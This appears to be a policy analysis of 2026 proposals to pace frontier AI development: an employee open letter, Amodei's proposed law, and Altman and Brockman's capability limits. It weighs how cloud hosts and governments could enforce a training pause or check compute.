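More than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026 that called for ways to slow AI development. They asked the US government to support international work on tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

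On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass these limits only after showing their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested measuring the gap by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

The table sets out whose cooperation each idea would probably need.

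| Proposal | Who would have to cooperate | What a host could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Employees: international tools for pacing | Governments, developers and chip owners in several countries | Chip counts and usage records |
| Amodei: risk assessments and outside tests | Developers | Very little |
| Amodei: power to block training | Developers, and hosts if a developer refuses | Disconnecting the cluster |
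| Amodei: waiting period | Developers | Very little, because AI research looks like other inference |
| Altman and Brockman: limits on ability | Developers and evaluators | Evidence of large undeclared training runs |

Hosts matter most when a government wants to block training or check what other countries are doing. They could do little to enforce the waiting period, because they cannot tell whether a model is writing code for its successor or for a bank. They also could not measure perplexity without access to the model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argues that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. If he is right, a host's estimate of training compute would be a useful second measure, since a developer cannot easily alter its host's bills.

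A government could most easily block training on rented chips, because it could go to the companies hosting the chips if the developer refused. To stop Anthropic, it would have to go to at least Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. On a hyperscaler's own chips, it would need inspectors or embedded evaluators with legal powers. A government that owns its clusters could pause them by instructing their managers, but other countries would have no reason to believe it had done so unless they could send inspectors. In the Gulf, the United States could add a pause to its licence conditions and enforce it at Stargate UAE through OpenAI and Oracle. Public research centres could stop granting time for frontier training, but their machines are too small for this to slow the leading developers much.

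A slowdown enforced only through cloud providers would affect OpenAI and Anthropic most, because they rent compute, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could continue on their own machines. It would also give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to buy chips and run their own data centres, where no cloud provider could check on them.
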